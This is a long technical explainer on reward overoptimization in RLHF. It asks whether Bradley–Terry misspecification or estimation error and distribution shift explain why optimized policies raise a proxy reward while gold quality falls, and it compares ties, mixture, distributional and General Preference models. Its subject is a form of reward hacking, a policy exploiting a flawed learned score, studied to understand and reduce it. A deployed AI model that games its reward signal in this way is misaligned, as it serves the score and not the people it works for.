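# Does a better-specified preference model reduce reward overoptimization?

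## Reward models, preference models and overoptimization curves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way of tuning a language model toward answers that people like. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score each response, and developers tune the language model to produce responses that score well. The score only estimates quality, and with enough tuning it keeps rising while quality, measured some other way, stalls or falls. Overoptimization is the stretch where quality falls.

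The usual reward model is based on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that a single score per response can account for all the comparisons. People's preferences may not work that way, so one possible explanation for overoptimization is that heavy optimization favors responses where the formula misrepresents preferences most. If so, the remedy would be a richer model, such as a general preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that one beats the other without scoring each separately.

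A competing explanation is that the preference model's formula is good enough and overoptimization comes from too few comparisons, or from comparisons of the wrong responses. If so, the remedy is to collect better data or optimize less, not to rebuild the preference model. Relying on more data is an equally serious mistake when the model cannot express the preferences behind the labels, since no number of labels will fix that.

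### From comparisons to scores

Write x for a prompt and y and y' for two responses to it. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a scalar score r and sets

P(y beats y' given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation of the formula, which assumes that a judge perceives each response's score plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the σ above.

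Fitting the scores takes a dataset of winners y_w and losers y_l. Each pair contributes the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset is ordinary maximum likelihood. In practice, r is a pretrained language model with a new output layer that returns a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives this as the standard recipe, with the number taken at the last token of the response.

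The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore determine only relative scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Because the zero point is arbitrary, researchers usually shift the scores before plotting them so that the untuned model's average is zero.

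### Two ways to optimize against a score

In this literature, a policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The base policy π₀ is the model before optimization.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows the top-scoring answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the top answer was "A sponge". At n = 100 it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a larger reward model, treated as ground truth, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. At n = 30,000 the top answer was about potholes and scored well on both models. Results for single prompts are erratic like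 this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

To say how far selection has moved the policy, researchers use the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from the new policy π. For best-of-n it has a simple form. Rank all responses by score and let u be a response's quantile, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The best of n independent draws then has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives

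KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL in nats | √KL | Highest possible win rate over the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), with the optimized score as the judge. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that both this and the KL formula are upper bounds. The paper's counterexample to the older belief that the KL formula is exact is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence cannot exceed log 2 however large n gets. The formula is close to exact for long responses, where drawing the same text twice is rare.

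Because KL grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n is an expensive way to move far. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. Its usual objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the base policy:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀).

Here β sets how hard to optimize. The best possible policy under this objective is the tilted policy,

π_β(y given x) = π₀(y given x)·exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

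where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π_β into the objective. It becomes (1/β)·log Z(x) − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π_β. Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flashy one 10% of the time, and the flashy one scores 2 points higher. At β = 1 the tilted policy gives the flashy answer 45% of the time, and at β = 3 it does so 98% of the time.

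In practice, training, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), only approximates the tilted policy. Tilting also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so stretching the scores doesn't affect it.

### Measuring the curve

Detecting overoptimization requires two measures. The proxy is the learned score that the optimizer raises. The gold measure is a trusted score, or a trusted judge that compares pairs of outputs, that stands in for true quality and is not used in the optimization.

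In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human judgments as the gold measure. They tuned summarization policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries by the labellers' judgment. With more optimization, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and at the highest levels the model's score was anti-correlated with their preferences.

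Measuring a smooth overoptimization curve takes a great many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a synthetic design that most later work has copied. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation. Then they optimized policies against each proxy and measured the gold score during training, which cost almost nothing.

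With d = √KL, and R for the gain in gold score over the base policy, two curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted, and their values differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, α determines the early gain and β determines how soon the curve bends downward. This β is unrelated to the β of the tilted policy, though the literature uses the same symbol for both.

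For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation of gold score when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or n of about 150. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, though reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β·exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at about 7.4 nats, and the gain returns to zero at about 55 nats.

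Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment out to n = 60,000, where the curve still predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing the two methods at equal KL, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same change in score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from the same year, reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats before true quality began to drop.

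These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, so the coefficients are of historical interest, but the method is still used. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeat the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They draw 8,192 responses per test prompt and compute the tilted policy directly by reweighting those responses, so the quirks of a training algorithm do not affect the results.

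Recent measurements don't always show a collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning against Bradley–Terry proxies and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy's gain was not matched in the gold score. Yet the gold score mostly levelled off, and its largest drop from a peak was about 0.1 standard deviations. They credit the KL penalty, but the evidence is thin. An exploratory run with a looser penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, against at most 0.007 in runs with tighter ones. The explanation does fit the older results, because Gao and colleagues had switched the penalty off in most of their runs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still shows the full rise and fall. With ordinary best-of-n, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school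 mathematics problems, climbs and then declines as the number of samples grows. The gold measure there is whether the answer is right.

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-n never does systematic harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the true reward under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the start. Its theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but that claim is too broad. The expected true reward under best-of-n is the average true reward at each proxy quantile u, integrated over u with weight n·u^(n−1).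 If that average rises, falls and rises again as u increases, the curve can turn twice. The theorem does hold when the average turns no more than once.

Where the proxy's errors occur therefore matters. As n grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1, on the responses with the highest proxy scores, and a proxy that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about those responses.

### Three sources of proxy error

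A preference model is misspecified when the true preference probabilities lie outside the set it can express. Suppose response A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score, cannot reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, and adding more labels would not change that.

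Estimation error is the gap between the fitted model and the best model of its kind, and it comes from having finite data. Suppose A's true win rate against B is 60% and annotators compare them 11 times. B will win the majority about one time in four, and scores fitted to those labels alone will then rank B above A. With 1,001 comparisons this almost never happens. Optimization amplifies the effect of such errors, because picking the highest-scoring response out of many favours responses whose scores are too high by luck.

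Distribution shift arises when the optimized policy produces responses unlike those in the comparison data. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy can learn that longer is better without limit, because nothing in the data contradicts it. The policy then moves to lengths where the rule fails, even if the proxy fit its training comparisons perfectly. In one setting that Wang and colleagues studied, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens over training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates this problem from the previous one mathematically. It first bounds the estimation error without shift, then extends the bound to a method that reweights the training comparisons to correct for the shift.

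Stiennon and colleagues gave a version of this list in 2020, attributing their reward model's failings to limited capacity, a small amount of data and a narrow range of summaries. A network too small to represent the right scores is also misspecified, but a larger network with the same Bradley–Terry loss would fix that. No network of any size can represent the cycle above, so only this second kind of misspecification is a reason to replace the formula.

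Any of these sources can bend the gold curve downward, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause. Gao and colleagues expected the decline to come mostly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, but that was their interpretation of the β term, and they did not isolate this cause. An experimenter can isolate one source by removing or reducing the others. Drawing labels from a Bradley–Terry model rules out misspecification of the formula, adding comparisons shrinks estimation error, and labelling fresh responses from the optimized policy reduces distribution shift.

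## Ways the Bradley–Terry model can be wrong, and the models meant to replace it

Three responses are enough to test the Bradley–Terry model. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds that A beats B, meaning log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that A wins. Under the model this equals r(A) − r(B), so the gaps around a loop cancel:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

If the sum is zero for every three responses to a prompt, some set of scores reproduces all the probabilities. One such set gives one response a score of 0 and every other response its log-odds against that one. If the sum differs from zero for even one trio, the model is misspecified. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, every term is 0.85 and the sum is 2.54.

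*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what must be true of annotators for the condition to hold. Each response must have a fixed score that all annotators share, and the random noise in the usual derivation is each annotator's personal bias toward each response. For any pair of responses, the difference between an annotator's two biases must follow a standard logistic distribution. Under this interpretation, the randomness comes from which annotator gets the task, and any one annotator would always give the same answer to the same comparison. Real comparisons can violate these assumptions in several ways, some much more harmful under optimization than others.

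### The wrong noise curve

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even if every response has a single score and the win probability rises with the score gap, because the curve may not be logistic. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, for instance, uses the cumulative normal curve, under which a response one point ahead wins 84.1% of the time and a response three points ahead wins 99.87%. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the one-point figure predicts 99.33% for the three-point gap. If Thurstone's curve is correct, that prediction overstates how often the lower-scored response wins by a factor of about five.

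In the extreme case, the judge never errs. If A beats B in every comparison, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits best. The labels are also the same whether A is slightly or vastly better. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' synthetic design is such a judge, so the standard benchmark for overoptimization does not follow the Bradley–Terry noise curve.

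Ties distort the curve more gently. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension from 1967 with a parameter θ ≥ 1 for how readily annotators call a tie. If Δ is the score gap r(y) − r(y'), then

P(y beats y') = σ(Δ − log θ), P(y' beats y) = σ(−Δ − log θ),

and the remaining probability is a tie. At θ = 1 ties vanish and the Bradley–Terry model returns. With θ = 5 and a gap of 1, y wins 35% of comparisons, y' wins 7% and the other 58% are ties. Most preference datasets don't allow ties. If annotators then toss a coin, y wins 64% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model reads the gap as 0.58 instead of 1. A true gap of 2 comes out as 1.30, which is more than twice 0.58, so no single rescaling of the scores fixes the error. The shortfall is bounded, though, and for θ = 5 it never exceeds 0.96.

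### Cycles

A cycle is a set of responses in which a majority prefers each one to the next and the last one to the first. A single judge can also produce a cycle by comparing responses on several criteria. Suppose a judge rates accuracy, clarity and tone from 1 to 3 and prefers whichever response scores higher on more of them. Response A scores 3, 1 and 2 on these criteria, in that order; B scores 2, 3 and 1; and C scores 1, 2 and 3. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone.

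Changing the noise curve doesn't help when majority preferences form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the higher-scored of two responses be the one a majority prefers, and they don't constrain the probabilities. They prove that such a score exists exactly when there is no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three responses is enough.

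### Annotators who disagree

Cycles can also appear when every annotator is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a version of an old voting paradox. One annotator ranks three responses C, A, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them A, B, C. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This population satisfies two of the assumptions listed by Sun and colleagues, since the shared scores can all be zero and personal biases can produce each annotator's ranking. It violates the assumption that the bias differences follow a logistic distribution.

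Pooling judges who each have a consistent ranking can only produce cycles of limited strength. Any one ranking satisfies at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across a population of such judges the three win rates sum to at most 2. In the 70% cycle they sum to 2.1, so some of the individual judges must be inconsistent.

Annotator disagreement can make the Bradley–Terry model wrong even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is the majority winner, beating A and B 60% of the time each. But A always beats B, and if all three pairs are equally common in the data, this gives A the highest Bradley–Terry score. A's fitted score is 0.31 above C's, which implies that A beats C 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

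Pairwise votes may not reveal that annotators disagree. If half of them rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if rankings were spread evenly over all six possible orders. In the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report the general result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

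### Dependence on the alternative shown

In Sun and colleagues' account, an annotator's bias toward a response doesn't depend on what appears beside it. Comparisons can break this rule and still produce a sensible ranking. Suppose a short correct answer A and a long correct answer B are equally popular, and C is a copy of B with one figure wrong. When C is compared with B, the error stands out, and B wins 95% of the time. When C is compared with A, few annotators notice the error, and A wins only 60% of the time.

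Since A and B are evenly matched, the Bradley–Terry model requires them to do equally well against C. They don't, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.54, the same as for the 70% cycle. The sum therefore measures how far the probabilities are from the model, but doesn't show whether a ranking exists. If each pair were compared equally often, the fitted model would rank B above A purely because B beats C more often than A does.

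### How common the failures are

Several published figures on preference cycles don't measure how often cycles occur in real preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues find that about 6% of simulated populations have cyclic preferences over three responses. They drew the share of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings uniformly at random, so the figure doesn't describe any actual group of people. Their main theorem has the same limitation because it assumes that three or more labellers each rank n responses at random. Under that assumption, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

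If labellers rank responses at random, no response is better than any other, and every pair splits 50–50 across the wider population the labellers come from. A Bradley–Terry model with equal scores describes that population exactly. The cycles arise because a panel is a small sample of it, so they are estimation error rather than misspecification, unless those few labellers are the only people whose preferences matter. However, Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data.

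Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built test sets of 216 to 363 preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on helpfulness, honesty and other criteria. They made the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example judging A against B on honesty and B against C on helpfulness. These sets test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often annotators following one instruction produce one. An appendix does give several examples that the paper presents as cycles without a change of criterion.

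The evidence for near-ties is more direct. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue comparisons, which trained ten reward models and averaged the gaps between their scores for the two responses in each comparison. The average gap was close to zero for much of the data. In one example, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and the annotator had to choose between "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average gap was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the models. Because these were Bradley–Terry models, some of the small gaps could reflect disagreement between annotators rather than indifference. Still, forced choices between nearly equal responses seem to be common in at least one widely used dataset.

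### When the ranking is right and the probabilities are wrong

Sun and colleagues call a learned score order-consistent if it ranks every pair of responses the same way as the true score r. The learned score then equals h(r) for some strictly increasing function h. They argue that order consistency is sufficient for optimization, at least for methods that sample candidates and choose among them.

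For best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, the argument is airtight: replacing r with h(r) leaves the gold score the same at every n.

Assuming the wrong noise curve also tends to preserve the ranking of responses. Munos and colleagues prove that when both responses in each pair come from the same policy and data are unlimited, the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives each response the correct average win rate against that policy. If each response has a single true score, and some other increasing curve converts score differences into preference probabilities, then a better response has a higher average win rate and therefore a higher fitted score. The same-policy condition matters because a misspecified model's fitted scores depend on which responses are sampled for comparison.

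Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose the base policy gives responses with true scores 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 90%, 9% and 1%, and a proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 1 and 4. At β = 1, tilting the policy on the true scores would raise the probability of the best response from 1% to 6%, whereas tilting on the proxy raises it to 32%. The KL divergence from the base policy is then 0.91 nats instead of 0.12. A developer who chose β based on the true scores would therefore move the policy much further than intended.

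The overshoot still doesn't make quality fall. For the tilted policy, the rate at which the average true score changes with β is the covariance between r and h(r) under that policy:

dE[r]/dβ = E[r·h(r)] − E[r]·E[h(r)].

When the proxy is an increasing function of the true score, the two never have negative covariance, so tilting the policy further toward the proxy can only raise the average true score or leave it level. Tilting on a stretched proxy is less efficient, however. In the example, it brings the average true score to 0.79, while tilting on the true scores would have reached 0.83 at the same divergence. PPO only approximates the tilted policy, so the guarantee does not strictly carry over to it. Still, a wrong noise curve on its own is a weak explanation for overoptimization. For the gold score to start falling, the proxy must rank some responses wrongly or training must stray from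 the ideal solution.

Order consistency is harder to guarantee from noisy labels than Sun and colleagues' discussion might suggest. They show that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels also gets nearly all the true rankings right. This result requires agreement above 85%, and no model can agree with the labels more often than the annotators are right. They also calculate annotator accuracy for normally distributed scores at four levels of skill and response diversity. Accuracy ranges from 67% to 84%, so none of those cases meets the condition.

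### Replacements that keep or extend the score

The tie model, the smallest change, keeps one score per response and adds a likelihood for tied labels. For datasets collected without a tie option, Liu, Ge and Zhu correct the training loss for the bias that forced choices introduce. Because human preference data with ties are scarce, they tested training on tied labels using ties assigned by language models. Sun and colleagues propose an even simpler model, an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won, with the log-odds used as the score. Neither approach can represent cyclic preferences, because both give each response a single score.

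A mixture model addresses pooled annotators by giving each hidden type k its own scores and a population share w_k:

P(y beats y') = Σ_k w_k·σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y')).

Three types with equal shares and large score gaps reproduce the two-to-one voting cycle. The types are hard to learn because isolated pairwise votes do not identify them.

Distributional reward models give each response a probability distribution over possible ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a finite scale of whole-number ratings. The probability that y beats y' is the probability that a rating drawn for y exceeds one drawn independently for y', and equal ratings count as a tie. If the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The paper presents rating distributions as a way to handle disagreement, since a distribution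 with two peaks can represent a response that divides annotators.

Drawing the ratings independently limits what this model can represent. Suppose half the annotators rate A at 5 and B at 4, and the other half rate A at 2 and B at 1. Everyone prefers A, but independent draws sometimes pair a harsh rating of A with a generous rating of B, so the model puts A's win probability at 75%. The model can produce cycles, as nontransitive dice do. With faces 2, 4, 9 on one die, 1, 6, 8 on the next and 3, 5, 7 on the last, each die beats the next five times in nine, and the last beats the first equally often. But by a classical result on such dice, the lowest win probability in a cycle of three independent draws cannot exceed about 62%, so the model cannot reproduce a voting cycle in which each option beats the next by two votes to one.

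A network avoids all these restrictions if it reads the prompt and both responses as one text and learns to predict the winner. In principle it can fit any table of win probabilities, including ones where the judgment of a response depends on which response it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues object that comparing every pair among 1,000 responses takes 499,500 runs of the network, against 1,000 for a scalar reward model. They also object that the prediction can change when the two responses swap places, even if their order was randomized during training. Averaging over both orders removes this inconsistency but doubles the number of runs.

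### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to be as flexible as a network that takes both responses as input, while using about as much compute as a scalar score. Its network takes the prompt and one response and returns the response's embedding, a vector of 2k numbers treated as k pairs (a₁, b₁), …, (a_k, b_k).

To compare two responses, the model takes the matching pair from each and computes

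a·b' − b·a'.

In matrix terms, it multiplies the first response's pair by the block

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |

which turns it by 90 degrees, and then takes the inner product with the second response's pair. The block is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses its sign. As a result, swapping the responses reverses the sign of the comparison. The two win probabilities always sum to 1, and a response is level with itself.

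A separate part of the network reads only the prompt and produces a non-negative weight λ_l(x) for each pair. The overall preference score is

s(y, y') = Σ_l λ_l(x)·(a_l·b'_l − b_l·a'_l),

and σ(s) is the probability that y beats y', up to a fixed temperature that multiplies s in training. The idea is that different pairs might come to stand for different qualities, such as helpfulness or style, which matter more for some prompts than others. The paper writes its weighted formula with the opposite sign from its basic definition. The sign used here follows the basic definition, which is the one that agrees with the Bradley–Terry case.

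The Bradley–Terry case needs only one pair, with weight 1, where a is the usual score r and b is 1 for every response. The comparison becomes r·1 − 1·r' = r − r', which is the Bradley–Terry gap. Plotted as points (a, b), the responses all lie on a straight line, and each response's position along the line is its score.

A cycle appears when the responses lie around a circle instead, so two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle that the scalar model could not. If y is at angle φ and y' at angle φ', both at distance 1 from the centre, the comparison equals sin(φ' − φ). With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the comparisons of A with B, B with C and C with A all equal sin 120° = 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70.4%. A weight of 0.98 on the comparison lowers each probability to 70%.

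With enough pairs of numbers per response, the General Preference Model can represent any table of finite log-odds. Zhang and colleagues' construction uses as many pairs as there are responses, but half as many are enough when the number of responses is even. They tested versions with two to eight numbers per response. Eight numbers are enough to represent any pattern among eight responses but not every pattern among hundreds, so a small General Preference Model can also be misspecified.

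The practical version also scales every embedding to length 1, which limits the size of the preference score. A single pair can no longer hold both the score r and the constant 1. If an extra pair with weight zero takes up the remaining length, the model can still reproduce Bradley–Terry preferences, but only over a bounded range of scores.

| Model | Ties | Cycles | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
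| Bradley–Terry with ties | Yes | No | Still one score per response |
| Mixture of annotator types | Only if added | Up to two to one for three responses | Pairwise votes may not identify the types |
| Distribution of ratings | Yes, as equal ratings | Weakest link up to about 62% for three responses | Drops the link between one annotator's ratings |
| Network reading both responses | Only if added | Any | Many runs, and sensitive to order |
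| General Preference Model | Only if added | Any, with enough pairs | Small embeddings restrict the patterns |

### Optimizing a policy without a score

A policy optimizer still needs a number to raise. The simplest choice is the win rate against a fixed policy μ, usually the base policy. The reward for a response is then

w(y) = average of P(y beats y') over y' drawn from μ.

Because μ doesn't change, w is an ordinary scalar reward, and the tilted-policy formula applies with w in place of r. Zhang and colleagues average the preference score s instead of the probability. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that average is r(y) minus a constant, so their objective reduces to the usual one. Averaging probabilities keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and reduces the extra reward for beating an opponent by a wide margin.

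When preferences are cyclic, what the optimizer produces depends on the opponent policy μ. In the 70% cycle, suppose μ produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A then wins 50% of the time against μ, B wins 36% and C wins 64%, so optimization moves toward C. If μ mostly produced B, the best response would be A. Averaging over an opponent's responses reduces general preferences to a single ranking, which depends on the opponent.

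Munos and colleagues remove the fixed opponent by treating the problem as a game between two policies:

maximize over π the minimum over π' of P(π beats π').

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against every possible opponent. For the 70% cycle, it gives A, B and C equal probability. For the five annotators who split two to three, it always gives C, the majority winner, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit favours A. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when some response beats every other by a majority. Cycles among the losing responses then don't matter. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

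Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player, with weight τ, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches this equilibrium through a form of self-play. At each step, it blends the current policy with the base policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities and renormalizing. It then estimates how often each response beats responses from the blend and raises the probability of those that do well. Standard methods that play only against the current policy can circle the equilibrium without converging. With exact calculations over a finite set of responses, Nash-MD's distance from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) nats. For τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 nats only after about 80,000 steps.

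### Win rate as the gold measure

If no scalar reward underlies the preferences, an overoptimization curve can't plot a gold score. It can instead plot a gold win rate, the share of comparisons the optimized policy wins against a stated opponent, according to a trusted judge. If the opponent is the base policy, the curve starts at 50%. Overoptimization occurs where the proxy's estimate of the win rate keeps rising while the gold win rate falls.

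Ranking policies by win rate instead of average score can change which one is best, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Munos and colleagues give three responses scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that make the first response twice as likely as the second. A policy that gives the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average score of 0.73. Always giving the third response scores only 0.69, yet it beats the mixed policy 50.5% of the time. The second response's high score raises the mixture's average, but a win counts the same however large the lead. This restriction is artificial, but a KL penalty has a similar effect when it penalizes some mixtures less than others.

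The five annotators' preferences illustrate why a win rate should specify the opponent. Against an equal mixture of the three responses, A wins 63% of the time and C wins 57%, but C beats A 60% of the time head to head. The Bradley–Terry model picked A, which is the right response by the first measure and the wrong one by the second. Neither measure is obviously the better definition of quality, because three annotators rank C first and the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks A last.

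Comparing policies only with a weak opponent can also hide differences between them. Munos and colleagues trained several summarization policies from the same base policy and used a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge every pairing. A policy trained with a conventional reward model beat the base policy 99.0% of the time, and one of the Nash-MD policies beat it 98.2% of the time. That 0.8-point gap may be noise, but the Nash-MD policy beat the conventionally trained one 59.8% of the time, a difference that comparisons with the base policy alone would have missed. A policy trained only to beat the base policy won 94.3% of the time against it and 14.8% against the conventionally trained policy. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and warn against treating these results as a contest between methods.

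With cyclic preferences, the same training run can look like progress against one comparison policy and overoptimization against another. For example, a policy that gives A 80% of the time could be trained on a proxy with exactly correct win probabilities until it always gives C. Its gold win rate against the starting policy would rise from 50% to 64%. Against a policy that gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, it would fall from 60% to 36%.

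## Overoptimization when the Bradley–Terry model is correct

The gold-model experiments come close to a case where the Bradley–Terry model is correct. One scalar reward generates all the labels, so preferences can't form cycles and there are no annotators to disagree. The gold score still falls as optimization continues, which suggests that overoptimization doesn't require misspecification.

The test doesn't fully match the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes noisy labels, because Gao and colleagues used deterministic ones. They also tried sampling the labels, but the results were noisier. The mismatch is a poor explanation for the falling curves, though, because a Bradley–Terry proxy trained on unlimited deterministic labels would still learn the right ranking.

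In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used labels that were closer to the Bradley–Terry formula. They drew each label with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by a 13-billion-parameter gold model, then mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random. If mislabelling means flipping the label, every win probability falls between 30% and 70%, but the better response is still more likely to win, so this too is only an error in the noise curve. They trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on the labels and ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. On both datasets, the proxy reward rose significantly while the gold reward peaked and then declined.

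### One unlucky label

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example in which preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The proxy learns a separate score for each response, so it can represent the true scores exactly. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third once.

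The first response should beat the third 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the third wins the only comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood pushes its score above the first's without limit. A policy optimized hard enough against this proxy always gives the third response, which is worth nothing.

A base policy makes the whole curve visible. Suppose it gives the first response 18% of the time, the second 80% and the third 2%. After the unlucky label, the proxy ranks the third response on top and the first next. Best-of-n then returns the first response only if the n draws include it and miss the third, so the expected gold score is

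0.98^n − 0.80^n.

With the unlucky label, the gold score starts at 0.18, peaks at 0.72 when n = 12, and falls to 0.13 by n = 100. With the lucky label, it climbs steadily toward 1. Averaged over both outcomes, it peaks at 0.89 near n = 20 and then falls toward 0.73, so the rise and fall isn't limited to the unlucky dataset.

Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a general preference model wouldn't help here. The data would still contain only one comparison of the first and third responses, so a general model fitted by maximum likelihood would predict that the third always wins.

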